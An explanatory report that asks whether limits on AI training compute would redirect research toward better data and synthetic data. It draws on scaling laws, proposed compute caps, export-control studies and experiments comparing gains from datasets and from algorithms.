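# Would limits on AI computing power push research toward data quality and synthetic data?

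## What does it mean to say a compute cap would push AI research toward data?

A compute cap is a binding limit on the computing power that a developer may use to train AI models, or on the chips it may hold. Several research groups have proposed an international cap to slow or halt the development of dangerous AI systems. A common worry is that developers who couldn't train larger models would put their people and money into better training data, including data that AI models generate, and their models would keep improving. In that case, a cap would delay dangerous systems by less than its supporters hope.

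The worry contains more than one prediction, and the evidence for them is uneven. Separating them takes some vocabulary.

### Training compute

Compute, as AI researchers use the word, is the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train or run a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, say. A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The adjustable numbers inside the model are its parameters. A standard approximation connects these quantities:

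C = 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make the model's prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion of them for any one token, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). N is therefore 49 billion, and D is 33 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly thirty times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, which Lohn and Musser, in *AI and Compute* (2022), put at 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

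That figure covers only pretraining, the first long training run on a large corpus. Developers then tune the model on chosen examples and tasks in post-training, which uses more compute.

D is the number of tokens, regardless of their content. A developer with a fixed C can halve the parameters and double the tokens, or the reverse. It can also replace less useful tokens with more useful ones without changing C, apart from any compute used to find or make the better text. The worry is that a compute cap leaves developers free to improve their data in this way.

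### Caps and export controls

A FLOP cap limits the number of operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk, proposes banning any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaving smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute was nearly ten times the 10²⁴ limit. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) instead describes a cap on a developer's total computation over a period, for example 10²¹ FLOP a month. Developers could still run any number of small data experiments under a ban on large runs, but under a monthly budget every experiment would use up operations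 that could have gone into the final model.

A hardware cap limits the chips a developer can have. Barnett gives the example of 5,000 trillion operations per second, which allows five of Nvidia's H100 chips or sixteen of its older A100s. Scher and colleagues combine both kinds of cap. Under their hardware cap, nobody could gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At their peak rate, which real training never quite reaches, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A hardware cap on its own therefore limits how fast a developer can use compute, but a developer willing to wait can still use a good deal.

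Newer proposals limit what companies do with their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that AI companies use a smaller share of it for work that makes models more capable, and disclose how they divide it so that auditors can verify the change. In the paper's example, that share falls from about two thirds to a fifth. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies devote perhaps 70% of compute to outside customers and 25% to safety work that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. Such rules would limit data work directly, because Dean and Larsen count data experiments, data generation and data filtering as work that makes models more capable.

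No international cap is in force. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) reviews proposals to stop training runs above a threshold and combines them into one framework, the "Compute Pause Button". But in September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying the United States must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that even the executive behind the industry's proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable.

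Nobody has watched developers respond to a global cap, and the nearest substitute is US export controls. Since 2022 these rules have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese labs offer some evidence of what developers do when chips are scarce. The comparison is imperfect because the controls don't limit the size of a training run, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro while they were in force. Some restricted chips also appear to have reached China anyway. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an early 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US lab Anthropic, discusses reports that DeepSeek held about 50,000 Nvidia chips. Some were of a type that China could buy legally until October 2023, some were of a weaker type that was still legal to buy, and any H100s among them must have been smuggled. Amodei, who was arguing for stricter controls and could not confirm the chip count,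 concluded that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. If that is even roughly right, Chinese labs felt less pressure to change course than a tight cap would create.

But export controls, unlike a global cap, limit only some developers, and those developers can learn from the unrestricted ones. Lifland and colleagues give this as one reason slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have less capable American models to train on. Under a global cap, no lab could lawfully build the next, stronger model for others to copy. Chinese results may therefore overstate what data can do.

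### What counts as better data

Data curation means selecting, cleaning, deduplicating and mixing existing data. OpenWebText, a public dataset from 2019, contained about 9 billion tokens after filtering, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, starts from scrapes of the whole web and filters them with a classifier, a small model that predicts which text will improve a larger one. Researchers usually test such a filter with an ablation, a small training run that changes only one thing. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, compares these and other datasets and warns that curation draws on a finite stock of text.

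Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has written or rewritten. Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on text from OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o. In a joint article, the research group Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter estimated that generating this text took about 25% as much compute as pretraining phi-4, and called phi-4 an extreme case.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Distillation overlaps with synthetic data, and phi-4 is an example of both, although Epoch AI uses "distillation" only for students that copy a teacher's numerical predictions and not just its finished text. Developers can also distill their own models. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how DeepSeek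 first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to match them.

A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a task with an automatic or human grader, in which a model learns by trial and error. It might be a replica of a shopping website where the model must buy something, or a programming exercise with tests that the code must pass. Environments are training data in a broad sense, since they determine what the model learns from. Models can now help to build them. Kimi K2's developers, for example, used models to generate the tools, tasks and grading criteria for training Kimi K2, a Chinese model.

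Researchers compare any of these with extra chips by using a compute multiplier, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach the same capability. In Amodei's illustration, a 2× multiplier lets a developer reach a given score on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million. An experimenter can measure a new dataset's multiplier by training a model on the old dataset, finding the smallest training run on the new dataset that matches its score, and dividing the first run's compute by the second's. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a 3× multiplier would let a developer reach a capability that used to take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

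Researchers commonly call the sum of all such gains algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "a bit of a misnomer" because many estimates include better data as well as better algorithms. Readers can learn little about data from a figure for algorithmic progress unless its source separates the effects of data and algorithms.

The effect of a cap also depends on which compute it counts. Regulators usually add up the compute used for pretraining and post-training the finished model. Epoch AI notes that the EU AI Act also counts compute used to generate synthetic data, while the Biden administration's now-defunct executive order on AI did not. Current policies typically ignore the compute used to develop a teacher model. If a cap left out these uses, a developer could use a lot of compute to produce data and stay within the limit. Developers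 would then shift toward data partly because that compute isn't counted, whatever the merits of the data.

### The claim in three parts

With these terms the worry divides into three statements.

1. Substitution: better data can replace compute, so that a model trained with less compute reaches the same capability.
2. Main lever: once compute is capped, data is the most important means of progress left, ahead of algorithms and engineering.
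3. Reallocation: developers would in fact move people and money into data.

Any of these could be true without the others. Data might replace a good deal of compute, but labs short of chips might still turn first to more efficient code because those gains come sooner. Or labs might spend heavily on data and gain little. An experiment that fixes compute and changes only the dataset provides evidence about substitution. Testing whether data is the main lever also requires estimating what algorithms and engineering can still deliver, and how soon each runs out. Training experiments can't settle whether reallocation happens, which has to be judged from budgets, hiring and research output.

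Substitution has the widest support. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found that, in small training runs, newer datasets gave larger compute multipliers than newer model designs. Epoch AI thinks most of the measured gains may come from data, but it also takes seriously a rival explanation, that a few design changes help more as training runs grow.

The opposing view is that all kinds of progress depend on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so when compute growth slows, algorithmic progress slows too. Their result depends heavily on that assumption, and they describe their experimental evidence as limited. If data research depends on compute in the same way, better data could not make up for a cap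 for long. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that a pause on very large runs would hardly slow algorithmic research, which uses many small runs. That reasoning applies to data only if data research can also be done with small runs.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) makes the boldest claim in support of the main-lever statement, that better data has contributed far more than most recent algorithmic improvements. Millidge bases this judgement about past progress on experience in the field and acknowledges that the post contains no detailed evidence. Millidge also considers it possible that, in future, easy gains from data will slow and algorithms will contribute more, which is nearly the reverse of what would have to happen for the worry to hold. Scher and colleagues, who want restrictions on research alongside their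 cap, mention data as a source of progress but base their case on algorithms.

Reallocation, the idea that research effort would shift elsewhere, has the longest history. In January 2022 Lohn and Musser, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argued that training compute could not keep growing at its recent pace for much longer. The compute behind the largest models had been doubling every 3.4 months, and on that trend a single model would cost more than the entire US economy produces in a year by 2026. They expected a "partial re-orientation" of research toward more efficient algorithms and hardware and toward specific applications, and they expected skilled researchers to matter more than spending on chips. They did not list data among the new directions. They also doubted that efficiency gains could make up for slower growth in compute,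 because between 2012 and 2018 the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition had fallen 25-fold, while the compute in the largest models had risen 300,000-fold.

They were right that the 3.4-month doubling pace could not last, but the shortage they foresaw hardly arrived. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the training compute of the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, doubling about every six months, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter still growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The forecast therefore never had a proper test. A limit set by cost and supply is also less strict than a legal one, since a company that wants more compute badly enough can pay for it.

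Barnett comes closer to addressing an actual cap. In discussing the limits of a study of past innovations, Barnett calls it "plausible" that strong caps would shift research toward innovations that need less compute to develop and suit smaller training runs. This would include data methods only if they take little compute to develop. A CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers gives some reason to expect a weaker response, since more of them named talent than compute as important to the success of their projects. But most AI researchers do not train the largest models, and a cap would bind only those who do.

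None of these authors makes the full claim. Those who give data the most credit are explaining past progress, and those who predict that research would change direction do not say it would turn toward data. Leading labs were already spending billions of dollars on data while their compute was growing, so a rise in data budgets at a lab short of chips is evidence of reallocation only if it exceeds the rise at labs with plenty of chips.

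## Why would better data be worth more once compute is capped?

Better data helps any developer, but those under a compute cap may want it more because they can no longer get the same improvement by buying chips. The argument starts from a formula that relates a model's errors to its size and the amount of text it learns from.

### What a better token can replace

Researchers score a language model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

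L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect model because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. A/N^α is the error from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the error from training on limited text. The team estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that the team trained according to its findings.

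*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses calculus to find the best split between parameters (N) and tokens (D) for a fixed compute budget C = 6ND. At the best split, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so making the model slightly larger would lower the loss by as much as training on fewer tokens would raise it. The reducible loss is then proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

Now suppose that better data makes each token worth q ordinary tokens. The developer still processes D tokens, but the model learns as much as it would from qD. Writing D′ for qD gives

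L = E + A/N^α + B/D′^β, with 6ND′ = qC.

This is the original problem with qC in place of C. A developer with better data and compute C can therefore reach the same minimum loss as one with ordinary data and compute qC, and q is the compute multiplier of the better data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same device. It defines "effective data" as the number of tokens adjusted for gains in efficiency, and "effective parameters" in the same way, then adds their growth rates to get the growth of "effective compute".

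If q = 2 under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the better data cuts the reducible loss by about 10%, because αβ/(α+β) is about 0.154 with the 2022 exponents and 2^(−0.154) is about 0.90. The reducible loss falls from 0.221 to 0.199, and the total loss falls from 1.91 to 1.89. The change in the total looks small because most of the total loss is irreducible. But to get the same change from more chips, the developer would need 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the cap. With the better data, the developer would also train a model with about 37% more parameters on 27% fewer tokens.

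The 10% figure is approximate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed most of the original data from a published chart and found that the 2022 fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a cut of 11.6%. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, assumed the two exponents were equal and estimated them at about 0.353, which gives 11.5%. The equivalence between better data and more compute holds whatever the exponents are.

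### Where the equivalence breaks down

The derivation assumes that both datasets serve the same target, that q is the same at every scale, and that the developer has enough unique text, but any of these assumptions could be wrong.

The value of q depends heavily on what the developer wants the model to do. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) selected web pages that resembled the questions in ten standard benchmarks. Averaged over those benchmarks, the selected data had a compute multiplier of 4.7× over unfiltered data. But on one of their datasets, the multiplier was 10.4× for a test of easy science questions and only 1.8× for a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. On a different set of benchmarks, models trained on the selected data did slightly worse than models trained with an ordinary quality filter. A developer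 that reports a large multiplier may have made its model better at some things and worse at others.

Better benchmark scores don't always come with lower loss, either. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied filters that pick out web pages resembling a small, trusted collection. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on a science test, mainly by discarding bad pages. But for some collections, it left the model worse at predicting the trusted text than a model trained on the unfiltered web. A multiplier measured on benchmarks is therefore not quite the q in the formula.

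There is little evidence that q stays constant as training runs grow. In *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman corrupted training text with several levels of noise and found that loss followed a version of the Chinchilla formula with an extra term for quality. This supports treating quality as a multiplier on tokens, but artificial noise is much simpler than the difference between two web datasets. Gains from better algorithms also appear to depend on scale, which is a reason for caution about q. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of algorithmic progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP, whereas an earlier estimate that ignored scale put the gain at 22,000-fold.

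*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute widened. This is less of a problem for a capped developer than for a leading lab, since a run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses less than twice as much compute as Chinchilla's training run.

Hoffmann's team found similar scaling on different datasets but expected this to hold only while a model sees each text no more than once. Strict filtering makes repetition harder to avoid because it leaves less text to train on.

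### The price of compute under a cap

Data with q = 2 doubles effective compute whether or not a developer's compute is capped. A cap matters because it limits what else the developer could do.

In Amodei's illustration, a 2× multiplier saves $5 million. An uncapped lab would pay at most that much for data that gives this multiplier, because it could buy the extra compute for the same sum. A lab at its cap cannot buy the extra compute, so it might pay up to what the better model is worth.

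Economists call the value of one more unit of a rationed good its shadow price. Let p be the market price of a FLOP, and let λ be the extra amount a capped lab would pay for permission to use one more. An uncapped lab buys compute until the last FLOP is worth p, so a 1% increase in q is worth 1% of its compute bill, pC. For a capped lab, the same increase is worth 1% of (p + λ)C, because the cap makes each FLOP more valuable and a higher q gets more out of each FLOP.

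A binding cap makes better data worth more per FLOP, but it also reduces C, so the total value of better data to the lab could rise or fall. Suppose a lab that would have used 10²⁶ FLOP may use only 10²⁴. Better data now improves a run one hundredth the size, so the 1% gain is worth more in dollars than before only if p + λ is more than a hundred times p. It could be, if every rival is under the same cap and a small lead wins most of the customers. If customers lose interest in weaker models, the lab might reasonably spend less on data than before.

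### Scarcity and the direction of research

The theory of induced innovation addresses a more general version of this problem. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks argued that when one factor of production becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. High wages, for example, encourage labour-saving machines. Later economists objected that a firm should welcome any cut in its costs, whichever factor it saves. This objection is weaker when compute is capped, because a lab that saves money on salaries still can't spend it on more training compute.

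Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) models the idea more fully, with two opposing effects. When a factor becomes scarce, its price rises, which makes it more profitable to invent ways of getting more out of it (the price effect). But there is also less of the factor for an invention to work on, which makes the invention less profitable (the market-size effect). A cap on compute produces both effects because it raises the effective price of compute, p + λ, and lowers the quantity used, C.

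The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which effect is larger. It measures how easily producers can replace one factor with the other. In the simplest version of the model, the two factors are compute and skilled labour, and the long-run ratio of compute-improving to labour-improving technology is proportional to (compute/labour)^(σ−1). If σ is 0.5, compute and labour are poor substitutes, and a hundredfold fall in compute per worker raises this ratio tenfold. If σ is 2, the same fall lowers the ratio a hundredfold, because labs replace compute with labour and research shifts toward improving labour. The prediction that scarce compute leads to compute-saving research therefore holds only if σ is below 1.

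Neither theory applies only to data. If a new model design makes each parameter worth n ordinary parameters, effective compute becomes nqC, and doubling n helps exactly as much as doubling q. The same goes for a better training algorithm, or any other method that reaches a given loss with fewer operations. Faster code helps under a hardware cap, because it gets more operations out of each chip, but not under a FLOP cap. Scarcity gives developers a reason to look for compute multipliers of every kind. Where they look first depends on which multiplier takes the fewest resources to find, including compute.

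### Why small budgets favour strict filters

One reason to expect a cap to favour data curation in particular is that the best filter depends on how much compute the developer has. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using models that learn to match images to captions and a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. A popular type of filter kept roughly the 10% of pairs whose captions best matched their images.

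When a model processed 128 million examples, the filtered data gave an average accuracy 7.5% higher than the unfiltered pool across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered pool was better. By then the model had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times and had little left to learn from it, while the worse pairs were still relatively new to it. The best strictness for a filter also depended on how many examples the model processed. At 32 million, keeping the top 10–20% of the data worked best and keeping 40% worked worst, and at 640 million the order reversed.

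Mizrahi and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. The best share of the data to keep rose from about 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³. They never trained a model on the same text twice, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that larger models can learn from noisier and more varied text, while smaller ones need a cleaner selection. If their fitted trend continued, the best share would be about 40% at 10²⁴ FLOP, and by about 4 × 10²⁵ it would be best to keep everything. This extrapolation goes well beyond the runs they tested. The shift was also much more gradual when they held model size fixed and only trained for longer. Nait Saada's team used another kind of filter and saw no clear trend with compute.

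Under a lower compute cap, developers could select text more strictly because smaller training runs need fewer tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the best ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter, which implies about 1.8 trillion tokens for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and 18 trillion for one of 10²⁶. The public web dataset Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, so its best tenth has 630 billion. The smaller run would go through that tenth about three times and the larger one about 29 times. Muennighoff's team found that the benefit of repeating text diminishes after about four passes. Developers capped at 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore still train on only the best tenth if they kept to this ratio, but many do not. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which would have required more than 50 passes through that tenth.

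The most extreme result is in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), which concludes that with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all. The paper compares a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with five filtered versions of that sample. The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute and, if the model was large enough, the best results at high compute. Large models even benefited from added documents whose words had been shuffled into random order.

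For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would become better training data than a standard filtered version only at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is a million times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose and about two thousand times the largest current pretraining runs, so filtering should remain useful under any plausible cap. Because compute can partly substitute for filtering, a developer that loses compute has to rely on filtering again.

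This gives curation a limited advantage over other compute-saving methods. A developer whose compute budget shrinks can tighten its existing filter, but it gets that benefit only once. Further gains require a better way of judging text. Selection also uses compute. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (2026) points out that compute-intensive selection methods look best when researchers hold only the training budget fixed, and that the comparison changes when selection and training share one budget.

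### Innovation under earlier export controls

Evidence on whether restricted firms really do innovate more comes mostly from US controls on Chinese companies, and the best studies disagree.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule that restricted sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. US officials first listed 77 product categories, then removed 18 after a review. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported restricted products with firms that had imported only the removed ones. Among the restricted firms, the value of these imports from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the comparison group. Their research and development spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%.

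The customers' patent applications rose by 65.1% in the restricted technologies and by 41.6% in other fields. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their applications related to those products, from a very low base, but their applications in other fields did not rise significantly. The customers seem to have adapted in many ways while the suppliers worked on replacements.

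Some of these results are fragile. When Liu and colleagues matched each restricted firm with a similar unrestricted one, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in research spending did not. The rise in total patents lost significance under another method, which used a much smaller sample. They also leave open whether the extra patents led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

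Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found the opposite for the Entity List, a US government list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. They compared listed Chinese firms with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. After listing, firms applied for 9.9% fewer patents, or 14.0% fewer after adjusting for quality as measured by citations. Firms that had previously worked with American inventors accounted for most of the decline. Firms without such partners applied for more patents overall, and firms with the largest stocks of patents had smaller declines than others.

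The two results are compatible if the 2007 rule mainly cut firms off from goods, while the Entity List also cut them off from collaborators. A global compute cap would resemble the 2007 rule in this respect, because AI researchers could still collaborate. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the studies also cover different periods and firms.

Neither study closely matches a global cap, because the Chinese firms could respond by replacing what they had lost. Under a global hardware cap, a developer could not lawfully use domestically made chips to get around the limit, so research like the suppliers' would not help it. The customers' broader response is a better guide, but patent counts do not measure how much of that work aimed to use less of the scarce input.

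Recent chip controls also left room to replace the restricted chips. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) found in *Throwing sand in the chips* that after the US controls of 2020 to 2023, American chip exports to China fell by 21%, but other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by an average of 66.2%. A country that can still buy the machines to make its own chips has less reason to economise on compute than it would under a cap that applied everywhere.

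## How much of past AI progress came from data rather than algorithms?

In the most direct experiment so far, improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 saved more compute than improvements in model design. However, the training runs were tiny, and over a longer period the largest single gain came from an algorithm, the Transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models. Applying either finding to a compute cap requires knowing how each kind of gain changes with the size of the training run.

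### Seven years of models and datasets

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published the experiment on Patel's site in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published recipe for building a model and one public dataset. A recipe covers the model's architecture, the procedure for adjusting its parameters, and settings such as the size of each adjustment. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss.

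They compared models trained on different datasets by scoring them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and plotting score against training compute. They could not use loss for this comparison, because a model best predicts text that resembles its training data.

On such a chart, the compute multiplier is the horizontal distance between two curves. Training on the 2025 dataset took about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the score that the 2019 dataset gave at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a multiplier of 12.0×. The newest recipe's multiplier over the oldest was 3.7×. Spread over six years, the gains are 1.51× a year for data and 1.24× for recipes. Because multipliers compound, it is natural to divide the credit by their logarithms, which attributes about two thirds to data.

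Patel and Han also checked whether the two kinds of improvement depend on each other. They trained one model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and dataset, using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, and modelled every score as an average plus a recipe effect and a dataset effect. This sum explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a better dataset seems to help whichever recipe a developer uses.

The combined gain from newer data and a newer recipe is smaller than the product of their separate gains. When Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and dataset directly with the 2025 pair, the gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Multiplying the separate gains from data (12.0×) and the recipe (3.7×) would give 44×. On these figures, a developer who already had the 2025 data would gain only about another 25% from the newer recipe.

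The small scale of the runs probably makes the recipes look less valuable than they are. The largest run used a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow, and many changes to model design help only in much larger runs, by keeping training stable or by reducing the compute needed to process long documents. Patel and Han think the main value of model research was to make large amounts of compute usable at all, which their runs could not measure. They also tuned few of the settings in each recipe, so they expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to exceed their error bars.

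The choice of benchmarks also matters. Models trained on The Pile, a public dataset that includes academic papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such text does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The datasets would probably have ranked differently on coding tests.

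In other ways, the experiment may understate data's contribution. Most of the datasets are selections from the same web archive, so the comparison leaves out synthetic data and text from paid experts. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with much of the progress of the last two years. The 12.0× figure therefore reflects the curation of web text, which is in limited supply.

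### Estimates of yearly progress

Most other estimates come from historical records. Researchers take models whose training compute is known, measure their capabilities, and calculate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability has fallen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, which made it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

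In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the lead author of that paper, covered the main estimates, including a separate one by Scher from 2025. Ho's own best guess also counts the compute used in post-training.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) |
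| Scher (2025) | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI (2026) | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The ranges are wide because companies often keep their training compute secret, and some of the trend lines are based on only a few models. The 2024 estimate also assumed that every lab had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly distort the result, and Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

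None of these figures separates better data from better algorithms, and Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could account for them. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10× a year, the later model would be about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar.

Ho thinks that better data and a few algorithms that gain from scale both contributed, but isn't sure that either contributed enough to explain the estimated progress. Better data doesn't easily explain why some estimates still showed very rapid progress after attempts to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data. In the year before the review, capabilities kept improving although training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by algorithms that gain from scale.

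### Algorithms that gain from scale

The main evidence for the role of scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, mostly at MIT, which was first posted in November 2025 and later revised. They replaced modern components of a small Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components, when replaced individually, raised the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Replacing four of them together raised it by a factor of only 1.33, although the separate measurements implied 3.55.

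The researchers got a different result when they compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token after another. As compute increased, the Transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's. The Transformer's advantage was about 8× in very small runs, and extrapolating the two curves gives an advantage of about 77× at 2017 compute levels.

The other large gain came from correcting how developers divided compute between parameters and tokens. A rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 put too much compute into parameters, and Hoffmann's team corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction raised compute efficiency 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend in training compute for notable models in 2023. Their formula gives about 18× at 10²⁴ FLOP and about 130× at 10²⁶. Measured against the old rule, a lab that moved from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶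 FLOP would appear to become seven times more efficient without changing its methods.

All the changes the team considered together amount to a gain of 3,360× between 2012 and 2023. The Transformer and the corrected rule account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a gain of 22,000× for the same period, which is 6.5 times the team's total.

This remainder isn't a reliable measure of how much data contributed. In the first version of the paper it was only about 3×, and a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a naive reader would conclude that data had contributed no more than that in eleven years. One of the paper's co-authors replied that the team had never claimed that data made up the remainder, and explained that their multipliers measure loss, whose relationship to performance on real tasks is poorly understood. Better data could have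 improved benchmark scores a great deal while barely changing these figures.

The remainder is also too uncertain to attribute to any particular cause. It doubled when the team revised the paper. If the measured difference in how LSTMs and Transformers scale is off by 25%, the total gain could be anywhere from 485× to about 36,000×, and the higher figure leaves no remainder. The experiments stopped below 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 rely on extrapolating the curves by more than four orders of magnitude.

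Gundlach's team trained every model on the same dataset, so they could not measure the effect of data themselves. They cite earlier work in which most older web datasets were within 3× of one another in runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. They also cite a newer dataset, DCLM-Baseline, whose creators claimed a 10× gain.

Their results and Patel and Han's conflict less than they seem to, because Patel and Han's 3.7× excludes both of the large algorithmic gains. Patel and Han's comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the switch from LSTMs. They also found the best model size for every recipe, which gave the 2019 recipe the benefit of the 2022 correction. Their experiment therefore compares data with the other, smaller changes in model design, and data contributed more. This is closer to the choice that a capped developer would face, because every developer already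 has the Transformer and the corrected rule.

### Less formal evidence

Millidge reached a similar conclusion in August 2025 by comparing Qwen3, a recent Chinese model, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. The two have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge attributes almost all of the improvement to its training data. The comparison does not isolate data quality, because Qwen3 was also trained on more data, which takes more compute. Millidge also says the newer data closely matches what benchmarks test. Llama 2 may well answer questions about old internet forums better, but Millidge considers that unimportant.

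Millidge suggested testing this by training models with old and new recipes on both old and new datasets, and expected the datasets to explain most of the difference. Patel and Han ran nearly the same experiment a year later and found that, at their scale, the datasets did explain most of it.

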